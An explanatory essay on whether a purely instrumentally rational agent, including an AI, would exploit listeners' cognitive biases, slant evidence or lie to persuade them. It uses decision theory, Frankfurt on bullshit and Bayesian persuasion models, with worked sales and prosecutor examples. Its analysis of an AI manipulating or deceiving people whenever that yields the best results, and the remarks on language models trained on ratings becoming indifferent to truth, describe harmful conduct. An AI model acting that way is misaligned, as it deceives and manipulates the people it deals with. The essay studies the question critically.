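# Would a purely instrumentally rational agent exploit cognitive biases to persuade?

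## The question and the terms it uses

Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions, including speech, that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. A persuader who needs a listener's cooperation can present the relevant facts and let the listener judge, or can choose words that exploit the listener's known errors of judgement, which may work more often. Whether an agent that cares only about results would exploit those errors is first a question about rational choice. It also involves psychology, economics and ethics, because the answer depends on how listeners respond, what the agent could lose by using the tactic, and what counts as a reason against it.

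In *Open Thread June 2010 Part 3* (2010), a user of LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, asked whether one can expect a rational agent to use the "dark arts" on irrational agents. For example, would a rational AI that has to convince a human to cooperate with it use rhetoric that exploits the human's biases? The user asked the same about a "friendly" AI, the forum's name for one whose goals are good for people. One replier said yes, explaining that people on the forum who write "rational agent" usually mean an instrumentally rational one, and that to such an agent words are "simply symbols to use to manipulate the environment". Another thought that a purely rational agent will of course use rhetoric, outright lies and other manipulation on irrational agents, and added that the sentence doesn't need the word "should".

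Both repliers inferred that the answer is yes directly from the idea of a rational agent. But the remark about symbols can be read in a harmless way that doesn't support that answer. A commenter on *Informers and Persuaders*, a 2009 post by LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, pointed out that anyone who communicates must change something in the recipient's brain, even an author who only wants to inform. In that sense, every speaker uses words to manipulate the environment. Answering yes requires the stronger claim that the agent chooses its words *only* by the changes they produce. Even then, one has to know which words produce the changes the agent wants, and what drawbacks using them would have.

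### Two kinds of rationality

The essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* is the source of the forum's standard definitions. Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. Instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values, or steering the future towards outcomes one ranks higher.

Epistemic and instrumental rationality usually recommend the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that actually contains petrol. Checking the bottle would correct this person's belief and keep them from drinking petrol. The two kinds of rationality conflict when a false belief is useful. Suppose a salesman closes more deals when he sincerely believes in a product, but the evidence suggests that the product is mediocre. It would be epistemically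 rational for him to believe that it is mediocre, even though he would sell more if he didn't.

The salesman's problem is with his own beliefs. Epistemic rationality is a standard for beliefs, not speech, so an agent could hold perfectly accurate beliefs, lie all day and commit no epistemic fault. Instrumental rationality does apply to speech, but only as it applies to any other action.

Instrumental rationality also leaves an agent's goals open. *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* states explicitly that "winning" need not come at other people's expense, since a person's values can include other people. An instrumentally rational agent might therefore value honesty for its own sake and present matters fairly for that reason. The hard case is a *purely instrumental agent*, which ranks actions only by their expected results and gives honesty or fairness no value in itself. The people who replied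 in 2010 seem to have meant this kind of agent, although the phrase "rational agent" also covers agents that value honesty.

### Where the means-end idea comes from

Philosophers often use "Humean" for the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. David Hume wrote in the *Treatise* (1739–40) that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger. On his account, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition or chooses means that are insufficient for the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that Hume held the Humean view. He went on to place the fault in the false belief rather than the choice, and many interpreters read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether.

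The sociologist Max Weber drew a distinction closer to the present question. According to the editor's introduction to Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a person who acts from *Wertrationalität* (value-rationality) pursues a single absolute value regardless of the consequences. A person who acts from *Zweckrationalität* (purposive rationality) has several values and limits the pursuit of each according to how much it would harm the others. Someone who tells the truth whatever happens is value-rational. A purposively rational speaker may also value truthfulness, but give it up when it would do too much harm to their other values. The purely instrumental agent is more extreme than Weber's purposively rational person because truthfulness is not among its values.

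Decision theory makes the means-end idea quantitative. An agent assigns each possible outcome of an action a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's *expected utility*, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. This rule ranks the available means, which the means-end principle alone does not do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent is incoherent if it intends an end, believes that it must intend a certain means to reach it, and does not intend that means. It need not be incoherent if it passes over a means that is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a traveller bound for Alaska may decline to fly if a ship also goes there. Exploiting a bias is usually one of several ways to get a person to agree, so an agent can intend the agreement, decline to exploit the bias and still be coherent. Only a rule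 that ranks the means, such as maximising expected utility, could require the agent to exploit the bias, and only where exploitation ranks highest.

### Biases and the "dark arts"

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of human judgement from what the evidence, or the person's own aims, support. Psychologists judge beliefs against probability theory and choices against decision theory. *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* gives the example of people who rate "Bill plays jazz" as less probable than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". This is a mistake because the second statement can be true only if the first is.

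A persuader can exploit three biases in a single sales talk. In *The Dark Arts*, a beginner's guide written for LessWrong, faul_sname invented Suzy, who sells solar panels, and Bob, an organic food shop owner who has calculated that panels would take more than thirty years to pay for themselves.

- *Anchoring* is the pull of a first number on later estimates, even where the number carries no information. Suzy mentions a $90,000 installation at a warehouse before she quotes Bob $30,000.
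- *Framing* is the effect of wording on choice when the facts stay the same. Suzy tells Bob that he loses $80 a month without panels, and not that he would save $80 a month with them.
- *Base-rate neglect* is giving too little weight to how likely something was before the new evidence came in. Bob has read that panels seldom pay off for shops like his. Suzy shows him a glowing report on his roof, and he forgets the figure.

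The numbers and sales lines here are made up for illustration. In faul_sname's own dialogues, Suzy uses different tactics. She gets Bob to agree to a string of easy statements, takes him for a walk so that he has less attention left for objections, and leads him to say for himself that panels would attract customers. The guide's author offered a popular book and some sales experience as evidence, and warned readers not to take the guide as rigorous. It is useful as a catalogue of what people mean by such tactics, but hardly as evidence that they work.

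LessWrong calls these techniques "dark arts", but its definition has changed over time. The older definition, in the LessWrong Wiki's *Dark arts*, covers rhetorical techniques that exploit cognitive biases to persuade, deceive or otherwise manipulate a person into accepting a belief irrationally. The current LessWrong entry is broader and covers deceiving or manipulating others or oneself for reasons other than finding the truth, whether or not a bias is involved. It also records a narrower use, for techniques that work equally well for true and false beliefs. The user who posed the question in 2010 asked about rhetoric that leverages biases, which fits the older definition best. One person who replied fairly complained that the label is itself a bit of framing, so "bias-exploiting persuasion" is a safer, if duller, term.

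### Four things Suzy could do

In a *fair presentation*, Suzy gives Bob the relevant evidence on both sides in a form that helps him weigh it. She accepts his thirty-year figure, explains that extra business from green-minded shoppers might lower it, and tells him how many of her past customers saw such a gain and how many did not.

*Slanted evidence* is true information that a speaker selects or arranges to favour one conclusion. Suzy slants the evidence when she describes the two shops whose trade grew and leaves out the eighteen whose trade did not change.

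*Bias-exploiting persuasion* means choosing a message because it works through the listener's bias rather than through the evidence it carries. Suzy does this when she mentions the warehouse price. The price is true and she hides nothing by mentioning it, but she does so because it will make her own price look small.

*Lying* is asserting what one believes to be false so that the listener will believe it. For example, Suzy tells Bob that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years, though she thinks his estimate of thirty is about right.

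Real sales talk mixes these, and they do not form a scale from mild to severe. A lie can succeed without exploiting any bias, because a listener who reasons perfectly will still believe Suzy if he has good grounds to trust her. The boundary of bias exploitation is also blurry. A commenter on *The Dark Arts* doubted that seeming similar to the customer belongs on the list, since a seller who seems different suffers an equally irrational penalty. Prices raise the same problem, because Suzy has to word hers somehow and there may be no neutral wording. Another commenter suggested checking whether Suzy, if Bob caught her and asked what she was doing, could without lying give him a reason he would accept.

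### Bayes' rule, and what the difference looks like in numbers

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The *prior* is the probability that a listener gives a claim before hearing the message, the *posterior* the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, their notes for a course at MIT, give it as

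posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds,

where the Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A factor above 1 supports the claim, and a factor of exactly 1 tells the listener nothing. A *Bayesian listener* is one who revises probabilities exactly in this way.

Suppose panels would pay for themselves within ten years at one in ten shops like Bob's, so the prior odds that they would do so at his shop are 1 to 9. Suppose also that Suzy's roof report is favourable for 90% of the shops where the panels would pay for themselves in that time and for 30% of those where they wouldn't. A favourable report then has a Bayes factor of 90/30, or 3, which makes the posterior odds 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If Bob ignores the base rate, he reasons as though the prior odds were even and arrives at 3 to 1, or 75%. If he buys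 whenever success looks more likely than not, the same entirely true report will lead him to buy if he ignores the base rate and to decline if he accounts for it.

Orloff and Bloom give the example of a disease that affects 0.5% of the population and a screening test that detects 99% of cases but gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the disease by about fifty, but the patient still has only about a 20% chance of being ill.

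Slanting causes a different kind of error. If Bob takes Suzy's two thriving shops for a random sample of her customers, each shop has a Bayes factor above 1, and he rightly multiplies the factors together. His calculation is correct, but he has misunderstood his evidence, which is really that a seller with twenty customers could find two happy ones. That would be nearly as likely if the panels did little for trade. Slanted evidence can therefore mislead a Bayesian listener who does not know how the speaker chose it. This suggests a rough test for bias exploitation, which is whether the message would keep its advantage over a fair one if a Bayesian listener with the same information took Bob's place. The warehouse price would lose its advantage, but the two thriving shops would keep theirs as long as the listener knew nothing of the other eighteen customers.

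### What the question could be asking

"Would a rational agent do this?" can mean at least four things, and the replies of 2010 ran several of them together.

The question can mean "would such an agent *ever* exploit a bias to persuade?" On that reading, the answer is yes if exploiting a bias has the highest expected utility in even one situation, however rare or contrived.

The question can mean whether the agent would exploit biases whenever doing so is to its advantage. If "advantage" covers every consequence that matters to the agent's goals, a purely instrumental agent would, but only by definition. If "advantage" means getting Bob's signature today, the answer can easily be no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wants health above all, intends out of habit to have a smoke, and so intends to light up. His intentions are consistent with each other but conflict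 with what he wants most. Suzy would be in his position if she made one sale by a trick and lost the reputation her business depends on.

The user asks whether one can *expect* a rational agent to use the dark arts, which is closest to asking whether it would do so by default, meaning in ordinary dealings, without special circumstances. The answer depends on facts that definitions can't supply: how strongly a persuader can influence people through their biases, how often listeners see through the attempt and remember it, and how far the persuader can trust its own view of what is worth persuading people of.

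The question can also mean *ought the agent to*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what would make an agent's attitudes and actions cohere from what the agent has reason to do. A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and knows that pressing a button will start it, is coherent if he intends to press it. He ought to press it according to theories that derive reasons from desires, but presumably not according to theories that derive reasons from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires. According to Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, a drawback of the view that practical rationality is only instrumental rationality is that it suggests being moral is not always rational. The replier who had no need of "should" was making a prediction, and could legitimately leave this dispute alone. Equally, a proof that the agent ought not to exploit Bob would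 not by itself give Bob any reason to expect that it won't.

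## Why an agent that values only results has no preference for fair presentation

To expect a purely instrumental agent to exploit Bob's biases, one needs an argument that runs from what the agent values to what it will say. The repliers of 2010 left theirs unstated, but it probably goes like this:

1. The agent sends whichever available message has the highest expected utility.
2. The fairness of a message is not among the outcomes the agent values.
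3. Some bias-exploiting message has a higher expected utility than any fair one.
4. So the agent sends that bias-exploiting message.

Steps 1 and 2, which describe the agent, imply that it has no *intrinsic* reason to present a matter fairly, meaning a reason that would remain if fairness made no difference to anything else it wants. The conclusion that it will act unfairly also requires step 3, which is an empirical claim about a particular speaker, listener and occasion. Step 3 could be true of Suzy and Bob in one meeting and false in the next because Bob's accountant is there.

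Step 1 is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four challenges to the claim that it covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that have no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. A different rule could change which message Suzy sends. If she is averse to risk, for example, she might refuse a trick that usually works but occasionally ruins her. But she would refuse it to avoid ruin, because a new way of handling risk doesn't add fairness to the things she values.

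### The best message and the best fair message

The expected utility of a message *m* is

EU(m) = Σₒ P(o | m) × U(o),

where *o* stands for each possible outcome in turn, P(o | m) is the probability of that outcome if the agent sends *m*, and U(o) is the outcome's value to the agent. In this formula the message affects only the probabilities. If a balanced report and a trick lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, they get the same score.

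Now suppose that Suzy considers only fair messages. These are a subset of all the messages she could send, so the best message in the full set can never score lower than the best fair one. She therefore gains nothing by limiting herself, as long as Bob would respond to each message in the same way whether or not she had done so. If Bob knew of the limit and trusted her more because of it, her fair messages would score higher, and she might do better with the smaller set.

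The two best scores are equal when a fair message is at least tied for first place in the full set. This happens if the truth is the most persuasive thing Suzy can tell Bob, if the drawbacks of every trick cancel out its gains for her, or if Bob is certain to sign after a fair presentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example of a superfluous means. A doctor is sure to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A second drug would neutralise the first, then recombine with it and relieve the pain. However little the second drug costs, the doctor seems to have no reason to give it. Suzy likewise has no reason to anchor a customer who is certain to sign anyway. In an exact tie, the agent's values don't settle which message it sends, so they still don't favour the fair one.

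### A worked example

Suppose a sale is worth 100 units of utility to Suzy and no sale is worth 0. Her fair message produces a sale 40% of the time, and her bias-exploiting message does so 55% of the time. The messages therefore have expected utilities of 40 and 55, before subtracting any downsides of using them. She prefers to exploit Bob's bias only if the downsides of doing so exceed those of being fair by less than 15 units, and she is indifferent if the difference is exactly 15.

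Suzy may lose something for certain by using the trick, such as an hour spent rehearsing, or she may only risk a loss. If she has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing 300 in later business, her expected loss is 15, which cancels the trick's advantage. In general, the largest expected loss she will accept is the value of success multiplied by the difference between the two success rates. For a sale worth 1,000, that is 150. If the trick raised her chances by only one percentage point, she would accept an expected loss of no more than 1 for a sale worth 100.

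The example also exposes a gap in the numbered argument. Suzy's choice isn't only between being fair and exploiting a bias, since she can also slant the evidence or lie. Suppose her options are as follows, with all the figures again made up:

| Message | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair presentation | 40% | 0 | 40 |
| Slanted evidence | 50% | 2 | 48 |
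| Bias-exploiting message | 55% | 10 | 45 |
| Lie | 70% | 40 | 30 |

Step 3 is true here because the bias-exploiting message beats the fair one by 5, but the conclusion is false because Suzy will slant the evidence instead. The conclusion follows only if the bias-exploiting message beats *every* alternative. As it stands, step 3 supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent won't send a fair message.

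### Indifference to truth and how it differs from lying

The agent has no intrinsic reason to prefer exploiting bias either. If Bob has become wary of sales talk and the trick now works only 35% of the time, Suzy will give him the fair presentation, though she is no more honest than before. A purely instrumental agent tells the truth whenever that works better. So the replier who thought that such an agent will "of course" use lies and manipulation was claiming too much, unless he meant only the cases where they work best.

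In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) used "bullshit" as a semi-technical term for what speakers say when they are indifferent in this way to how things really are. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot and chooses his sentences for that effect. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history.

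A liar, by contrast, must think he knows what is true in order to say something else, and he must fit the falsehood to the facts around it. When Suzy says that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years, she needs a figure that Bob can't immediately disprove from his electricity bills. The bullshitter has no such constraint, and what he says may even be true. According to Frankfurt, he misrepresents what he is up to by passing himself off as someone trying to convey information. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this indifference to truth and falsity "alethic indifference".

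Suzy's remark about the $90,000 warehouse fits the account well. The remark is true, but that is not why she makes it. She would make it just as readily if it were false and Bob couldn't check. Her care in choosing the number doesn't count against this reading, because Frankfurt thought that advertising and politics were full of bullshit produced by skilled craftsmen, who use market research and opinion polls to get every word right.

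Frankfurt also compared how much the falsity of a statement matters to different speakers. For most people it is a reason not to make the statement, though often a weak one. For St Augustine's pure liar, who lies for the pleasure of deceiving, it is a reason to make it. For the bullshitter it is "neither a reason in favor nor a reason against". The purely instrumental agent shares this indifference but doesn't always behave like a bullshitter. It will lie when a lie has the highest expected utility, and lying requires attending to the facts. It also needs accurate beliefs about its listener to tell which message will work.

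*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies Frankfurt's distinction to study language models. Its index compares how probable a speaker thinks each statement is with whether the speaker claims it is true. The index equals 1 − |r|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. For example, a speaker might think two statements are 90% likely to be true and two others are 10% likely. The index is 0 if the speaker calls only the two likely statements true, and 1 if the speaker calls one likely and one unlikely statement true.

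- An honest speaker affirms the likely pair and denies the unlikely pair. The correlation is +1 and the index is 0.
- A systematic liar does the reverse. The correlation is −1, so the index is again 0.
- A speaker who affirms one statement from each pair and denies the other has a correlation of 0 and an index of 1.

A purely instrumental agent's score on this scale would depend on how its customers respond to its claims. Among customers who check everything, it would score close to 0, as an honest speaker would. Among customers who buy whenever they hear "yes", it would say yes to every question, and its score would be undefined because the formula requires both yes and no answers. The index measures how closely a speaker's claims follow its beliefs, so it can't show whether a truthful speaker values truth or tells it only for the results.

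Some writing on language models blurs this distinction. *The Polite Liar* (2025) restates Frankfurt's criterion as assertion guided by what it gains from the audience rather than by the evidence, which is very close to steps 1 and 2. The paper applies this to models trained on people's ratings of their answers and concludes that truth carries "no gradient" in such training, meaning that a truer answer earns no extra reward. That doesn't follow from the criterion. If raters notice some errors and mark them down, truth affects the reward even though nobody rewards it for its own sake, just as Suzy's wary customers give her a reason to be fair.

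### An agent that values honesty

The first objection is that many agents care about honesty and are no less rational for it. The 2010 reply was about a "purely rational agent", and "purely" can mean two things there. It can mean that the agent is rational without lapses and always chooses the best means to its ends. It can also mean that the agent doesn't care how it gets its results, and so places no value on honesty. The second doesn't follow from the first, because normative decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as a minimal account of rationality, doesn't cover which values are appropriate.

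The phrase "values only results" is still ambiguous, because having told the truth can itself be a result. A utility function assigns numbers to consequences, and one consequence of Suzy's lying is that she has lied, which the function can give a low number. A means can also be part of its end, not just a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata, which is part of playing the sonata. If Suzy wants Bob to decide with a good grasp of the evidence, a fair presentation is part of what she wants, and a trick can't achieve that however many signatures it gets.

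Valuing honesty doesn't guarantee a fair presentation, though. Suppose Suzy adds 10 to any outcome in which she has been fair. Her fair message now scores 50, still below the unfair message's 55. If she adds 20, it scores 60 and she chooses it. But if the sale is worth 1,000, the scores are 420 and 550, and she exploits Bob. To ensure that she never exploits him, she would need a commitment to fairness that no gain could outweigh. If she gave fairness infinite value, any message with even a slight chance of being fair would have infinite expected utility, and the formula could no longer rank one such message above another. A flat rule that removes unfair messages before she compares the rest would work better.

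So the objection succeeds against the view that rational agents exploit biases simply because they are rational. It doesn't refute the numbered argument, because step 2 already excludes agents that care about fairness. But this makes the claim that the agent has no intrinsic reason to be fair much less informative, since it follows from how the agent is described. It doesn't establish whether any actual person or machine fits that description.

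### Norms of belief and norms of assertion

The second objection starts from epistemic rationality. Telling people things passes on beliefs, so perhaps the standards for believing extend to telling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys a large literature on a closely related idea. Timothy Williamson proposed that one must not assert something unless one knows it. He thought this rule was part of what assertion is, much as the rules of chess are part of what chess is.

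Ordinary conversation gives Williamson's proposal some support. People can challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. Many also find it improper to state flatly, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose, although it almost certainly will. Other philosophers argue instead that an assertion must be true, or that it must be reasonable to believe. Some doubt that assertion has a special rule and think general norms of cooperation and rationality are enough.

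Suzy knows what the warehouse paid and that trade grew at the two shops she describes, so her statements about them meet all of these standards. They are true, reasonable and well supported. A norm of assertion rules out her claim about eight years, but it permits the true statements she uses to exploit biases and slant her account. Such a norm covers only what a speaker may assert, so the objection would need a further norm covering why she selects one truth over another.

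Even lying isn't clearly a failure of instrumental rationality. Suppose a chess player wants only the prize money and can move a piece while nobody is looking. Doing so would break the rules of chess, but the rules don't give him a reason to care about playing properly. Norms of assertion can also be outweighed. Kvanvig (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, notes that all parties to the debate accept that one may violate such a norm if someone's life is at stake. A salesman's commission matters far less than a life, but the concession shows that these philosophers don't treat the norm as always decisive. They would need a further argument to show that it must outweigh whatever the agent is after.

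Honest speech can also lead to accurate belief in a more practical way. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky recommended asking whether every sentence one says to another person is literally true. He thought this habit builds skill at finding one's way out of one's own distortions. Frankfurt similarly worried that bullshitting could weaken a person's habit of attending to how things are. He didn't think lying tends to do this in the same way, because a liar has to keep the facts in view.

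If Yudkowsky and Frankfurt are right, careless speakers lose track of the facts and so choose worse means to all their ends. This is a good reason for a human being to be careful, but it is an instrumental one, which Suzy would weigh against the gains from careless speech. The size of the harm depends on how far an agent's speech affects its own beliefs, and an agent that kept the two separate would avoid it. The evidence for the harm is also thin, since Yudkowsky was generalising from his own case and said that he might be wrong to do so. His test also concerns literal truth, and the warehouse price would pass it.

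### An agent with limited computing power

The last objection is to the subset point. The best message in the full set is never worse than the best fair one, but finding it takes time and effort. Suppose Suzy would have to study each customer to find a bias worth 15 to her, and she succeeds with one customer in five. The search is worth 15 × 1/5, or 3, on average. If the time and effort are worth 4 to her, she does better not to look. Coding Horror's *Trust Me, I'm Lying*, a post on a personal blog, describes how always telling the truth saves similar effort, because you never have to decide how much of the truth to tell, or how to hedge and spin it.

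This gives a purely instrumental agent a reason to follow simple rules, but the rules don't have to be fair. "Mention a bigger price first" is as simple as "tell the truth", and Suzy can use it on every customer without studying any of them. A fair presentation can be hard work. To tell Bob how many of her twenty customers saw their trade grow, Suzy has to find out about all of them, while a slanted pitch needs only the two happy ones. Telling the truth is easy mainly for a speaker who already has the facts and doesn't mind what the listener does with them.

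The agent would also have adopted its rule of speaking plainly for the sake of results, and would drop it whenever it could easily tell that an exception would bring better ones. If Suzy's cost of searching fell from 4 to 2, the search would be worthwhile. An agent that could compose and compare thousands of messages with almost no effort would have hardly any reason to speak plainly just to avoid the work of searching, though it would keep any reasons that came from how its listeners respond.

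## What a listener's bias is worth to a persuader

Whether a persuader's best message is one that exploits a bias depends partly on how much more the persuader can gain from a biased listener than from an unbiased one. Economists have a model for calculating this difference. The calculation has to start with the unbiased listener, because a persuader can influence even someone who reasons perfectly, and only the gain beyond that comes from the bias.

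### A prosecutor and an unbiased judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) imagined a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge is Bayesian and knows what the prosecutor wants.

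The prosecutor can choose whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If his investigation settles every case beyond doubt, she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

He can do twice as well with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones too. Let *x* be the share of innocent defendants it incriminates, which is its false-alarm rate. Then

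P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, so 0.7x can be at most 0.3. The highest false-alarm rate she will accept is therefore 3/7, or about 43%. At that rate she convicts 60% of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), although she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

She makes no error. She thinks each defendant she convicts is 50% likely to be guilty, and half of them are. Everyone she acquits is innocent. Bayes' rule requires only that her posteriors average to her prior, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to spread her posteriors around that average. He makes her certain of innocence in the cases she acquits, and just confident enough of guilt to convict in the rest.

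The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She is right in 70% of cases (the 30% in which the defendant is guilty and the 40% in which she acquits), as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the prosecutor. She knows how he selected the evidence, so it doesn't mislead her, but he still gets twice as many convictions as he would from full disclosure.

His success depends on *commitment*, meaning that he must fix the design of the investigation in advance and report whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow also let him choose any investigation he can describe, including one with a finely tuned error rate. Commitment is realistic where the listener watches the test, as in a public taste test against a rival product, or where an institution forces disclosure. Suzy is seldom in that position, because nobody makes her publish a roof survey that came out badly.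 If Bob knows this, he will give her favourable surveys less weight. So 60% is the most a persuader could get from this judge, and one without commitment may get much less.

Slanting also helps the persuader here because the judge's decision jumps from acquittal to conviction at a single point. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a persuader does best by disclosing everything if its payoff is a convex function of the listener's belief, meaning that each further increase in confidence is worth at least as much as the last. Suppose Bob orders more panels the more confident he is, and Suzy's payoff from his order is 100 times the square of his probability. With a prior of 0.3, telling him nothing gets her 100 × 0.09, or 9. Telling him everything gets her 100 in 30% of cases, or 30 on average, so she would show him all her evidence. If her payoff grew with the square root of his probability instead,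 she would get about 55 by telling him nothing and 30 by telling him everything.

### The same judge with a bias

de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extended the model to listeners who make mistakes when they update their beliefs. A standard way to describe such mistakes is a formula from the economist David Grether, which puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (Bayes factor)^β × (prior odds)^α.

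If both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An α between 0 and 1 represents base-rate neglect, because it pulls the prior odds towards even, and an α above 1 gives the prior too much weight. The listener underreacts to new evidence if β is below 1 and overreacts if it is above 1.

Suppose the judge has an α of 0.5 and a β of 1. The prior odds of guilt are 3/7, or 0.429, and their square root is 0.655, so she reasons as though about 40% of defendants were guilty. Every guilty defendant and a share *x* of innocent ones get an incriminating result, so that result has a Bayes factor of 1/*x*. The judge convicts if 0.655/*x* is at least 1. The prosecutor can therefore raise *x*, the false-alarm rate, to 65.5%, and the judge will convict about 76% of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.655 = 0.758).

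With total neglect, α is 0, and any number raised to the power of 0 is 1, so the judge treats guilt and innocence as equally likely before she hears the result. The prosecutor can set *x* to 1, so that the investigation incriminates everybody and carries no information. If ties go to conviction, the judge convicts 100% of defendants. Without a report she would have acted on the 30% base rate and acquitted, but even an empty report makes her update, and she ignores the base rate when she updates.

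A conservative judge moves her belief in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose she goes only 70% of the way from her prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior, ν. Her belief is then 0.3 + 0.7(ν − 0.3), which reaches 0.5 only if ν is at least 0.3 + 0.2/0.7, or about 0.586. If the false-alarm rate is x, the correct posterior is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). Setting this equal to 0.586 gives an x of about 0.303, so she convicts in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.303, or about 51%, of cases.

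In general, if she moves a fraction *k* of the way from 0.3 to the probability the evidence justifies, that probability must be at least 0.3 + 0.2/k for her to convict. At k = 2/7, or about 29%, this minimum equals 1, so only proof of guilt will persuade her and the prosecutor's best policy is full disclosure. Below 2/7 she never convicts, because even proof leaves her belief short of 0.5.

| Judge | Correct probability of guilt at which she convicts | Innocent defendants incriminated | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
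|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total base-rate neglect | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Partial base-rate neglect | 40% | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Bayesian | 50% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Conservative, moves 70% of the way | 59% | 30% | 51% | 79% |
| Conservative, moves 2/7 of the way | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |

If a conviction is worth 100 to the prosecutor, the judge's partial base-rate neglect raises his expected payoff from 60 to 76. He would therefore accept an expected loss of at most about 16 to exploit it, since he could instead slant the investigation in a way that works on an unbiased judge. That kind of slanting accounts for 30 of his total gain of 46 over full disclosure. A Bayesian judge would never convict under the investigation with 65% false alarms, because an incriminating result would raise the probability of guilt to only 40%.

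The size of the effect depends on the exponent, which is invented here, and on the form of the bias. Suppose a judge underreacts to evidence in Grether's way, with α at 1 and β at 0.5. The highest false-alarm rate she accepts is (3/7)², or 18%, and she convicts 43% of defendants. But proof of guilt has an infinite Bayes factor, whose square root is also infinite, so the prosecutor can always get 30% of defendants convicted by disclosing everything. A judge who moves only a quarter of the way to the correct posterior is also "conservative" in the ordinary sense, but she never convicts.

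### Why the persuader's problem stays solvable

The prosecutor has an enormous number of possible investigations to choose from, and a biased judge might be expected to make his choice hopelessly complicated. It stays manageable because each of these judges arrives at a belief that depends only on her prior and the correct posterior. It makes no difference how the prosecutor produced that posterior. de Clippel and Zhang say that a rule of this kind "systematically distorts" beliefs, and they call the function that turns the correct posterior into the listener's actual belief a *distortion function*, D. For the judge who moves 70% of the way,

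D(ν) = 0.3 + 0.7(ν − 0.3).

For the judge with partial base-rate neglect, D multiplies the correct odds of guilt by the square root of 7/3, or about 1.53.

The prosecutor can find the correct posterior *c* that D turns into 0.5, and then treat the judge as a Bayesian who convicts at *c*. His best conviction rate is 0.3/*c* if *c* lies between 0.3 and 1. This reproduces the figures above: 0.3/0.5 = 60%, 0.3/0.396 = 76% and 0.3/0.586 = 51%.

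With more complicated choices, the persuader plots its payoff against the correct posterior, using D to work out what the listener would do at each point. It then finds the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upward. The height of this curve at the prior is the best average payoff the persuader can get. Economists call this method *concavification*. In the prosecutor's case, the graph steps from 0 to 1 at *c*, and the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to the top of the step, so its height at the prior, 0.3, is 0.3/*c*.

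The method covers Grether's family and conservatism, and de Clippel and Zhang also include people who start from a different prior than the speaker's, people whose beliefs drift towards what they would like to be true, and people who overweight small probabilities when they make choices. All of these mistakes meet one condition: two results that support each possibility in the same proportions must leave the listener with the same belief, whatever the speaker calls the results.

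Framing and anchoring, two of the three biases in Suzy's sales talk, don't meet this condition, because Bob's response to them varies even when the evidence stays the same. The model can therefore show how much base-rate neglect, the third bias, is worth to a persuader, but only experiments can show this for framing and anchoring.

### Biased listeners who are harder to persuade

The conservative judge is worth less to the prosecutor than the Bayesian one, so bias doesn't always help a persuader. De Clippel and Zhang proved a more general result for updating rules whose distortion functions are one-to-one, meaning that they never turn two different correct posteriors into the same belief. Given any two different rules of this kind, the persuader does better against the first in at least one situation and better against the second in another. Bayes' rule is of this kind, since it leaves every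 correct posterior as it is. So no bias of this kind makes a listener always easier or always harder to persuade than a Bayesian.

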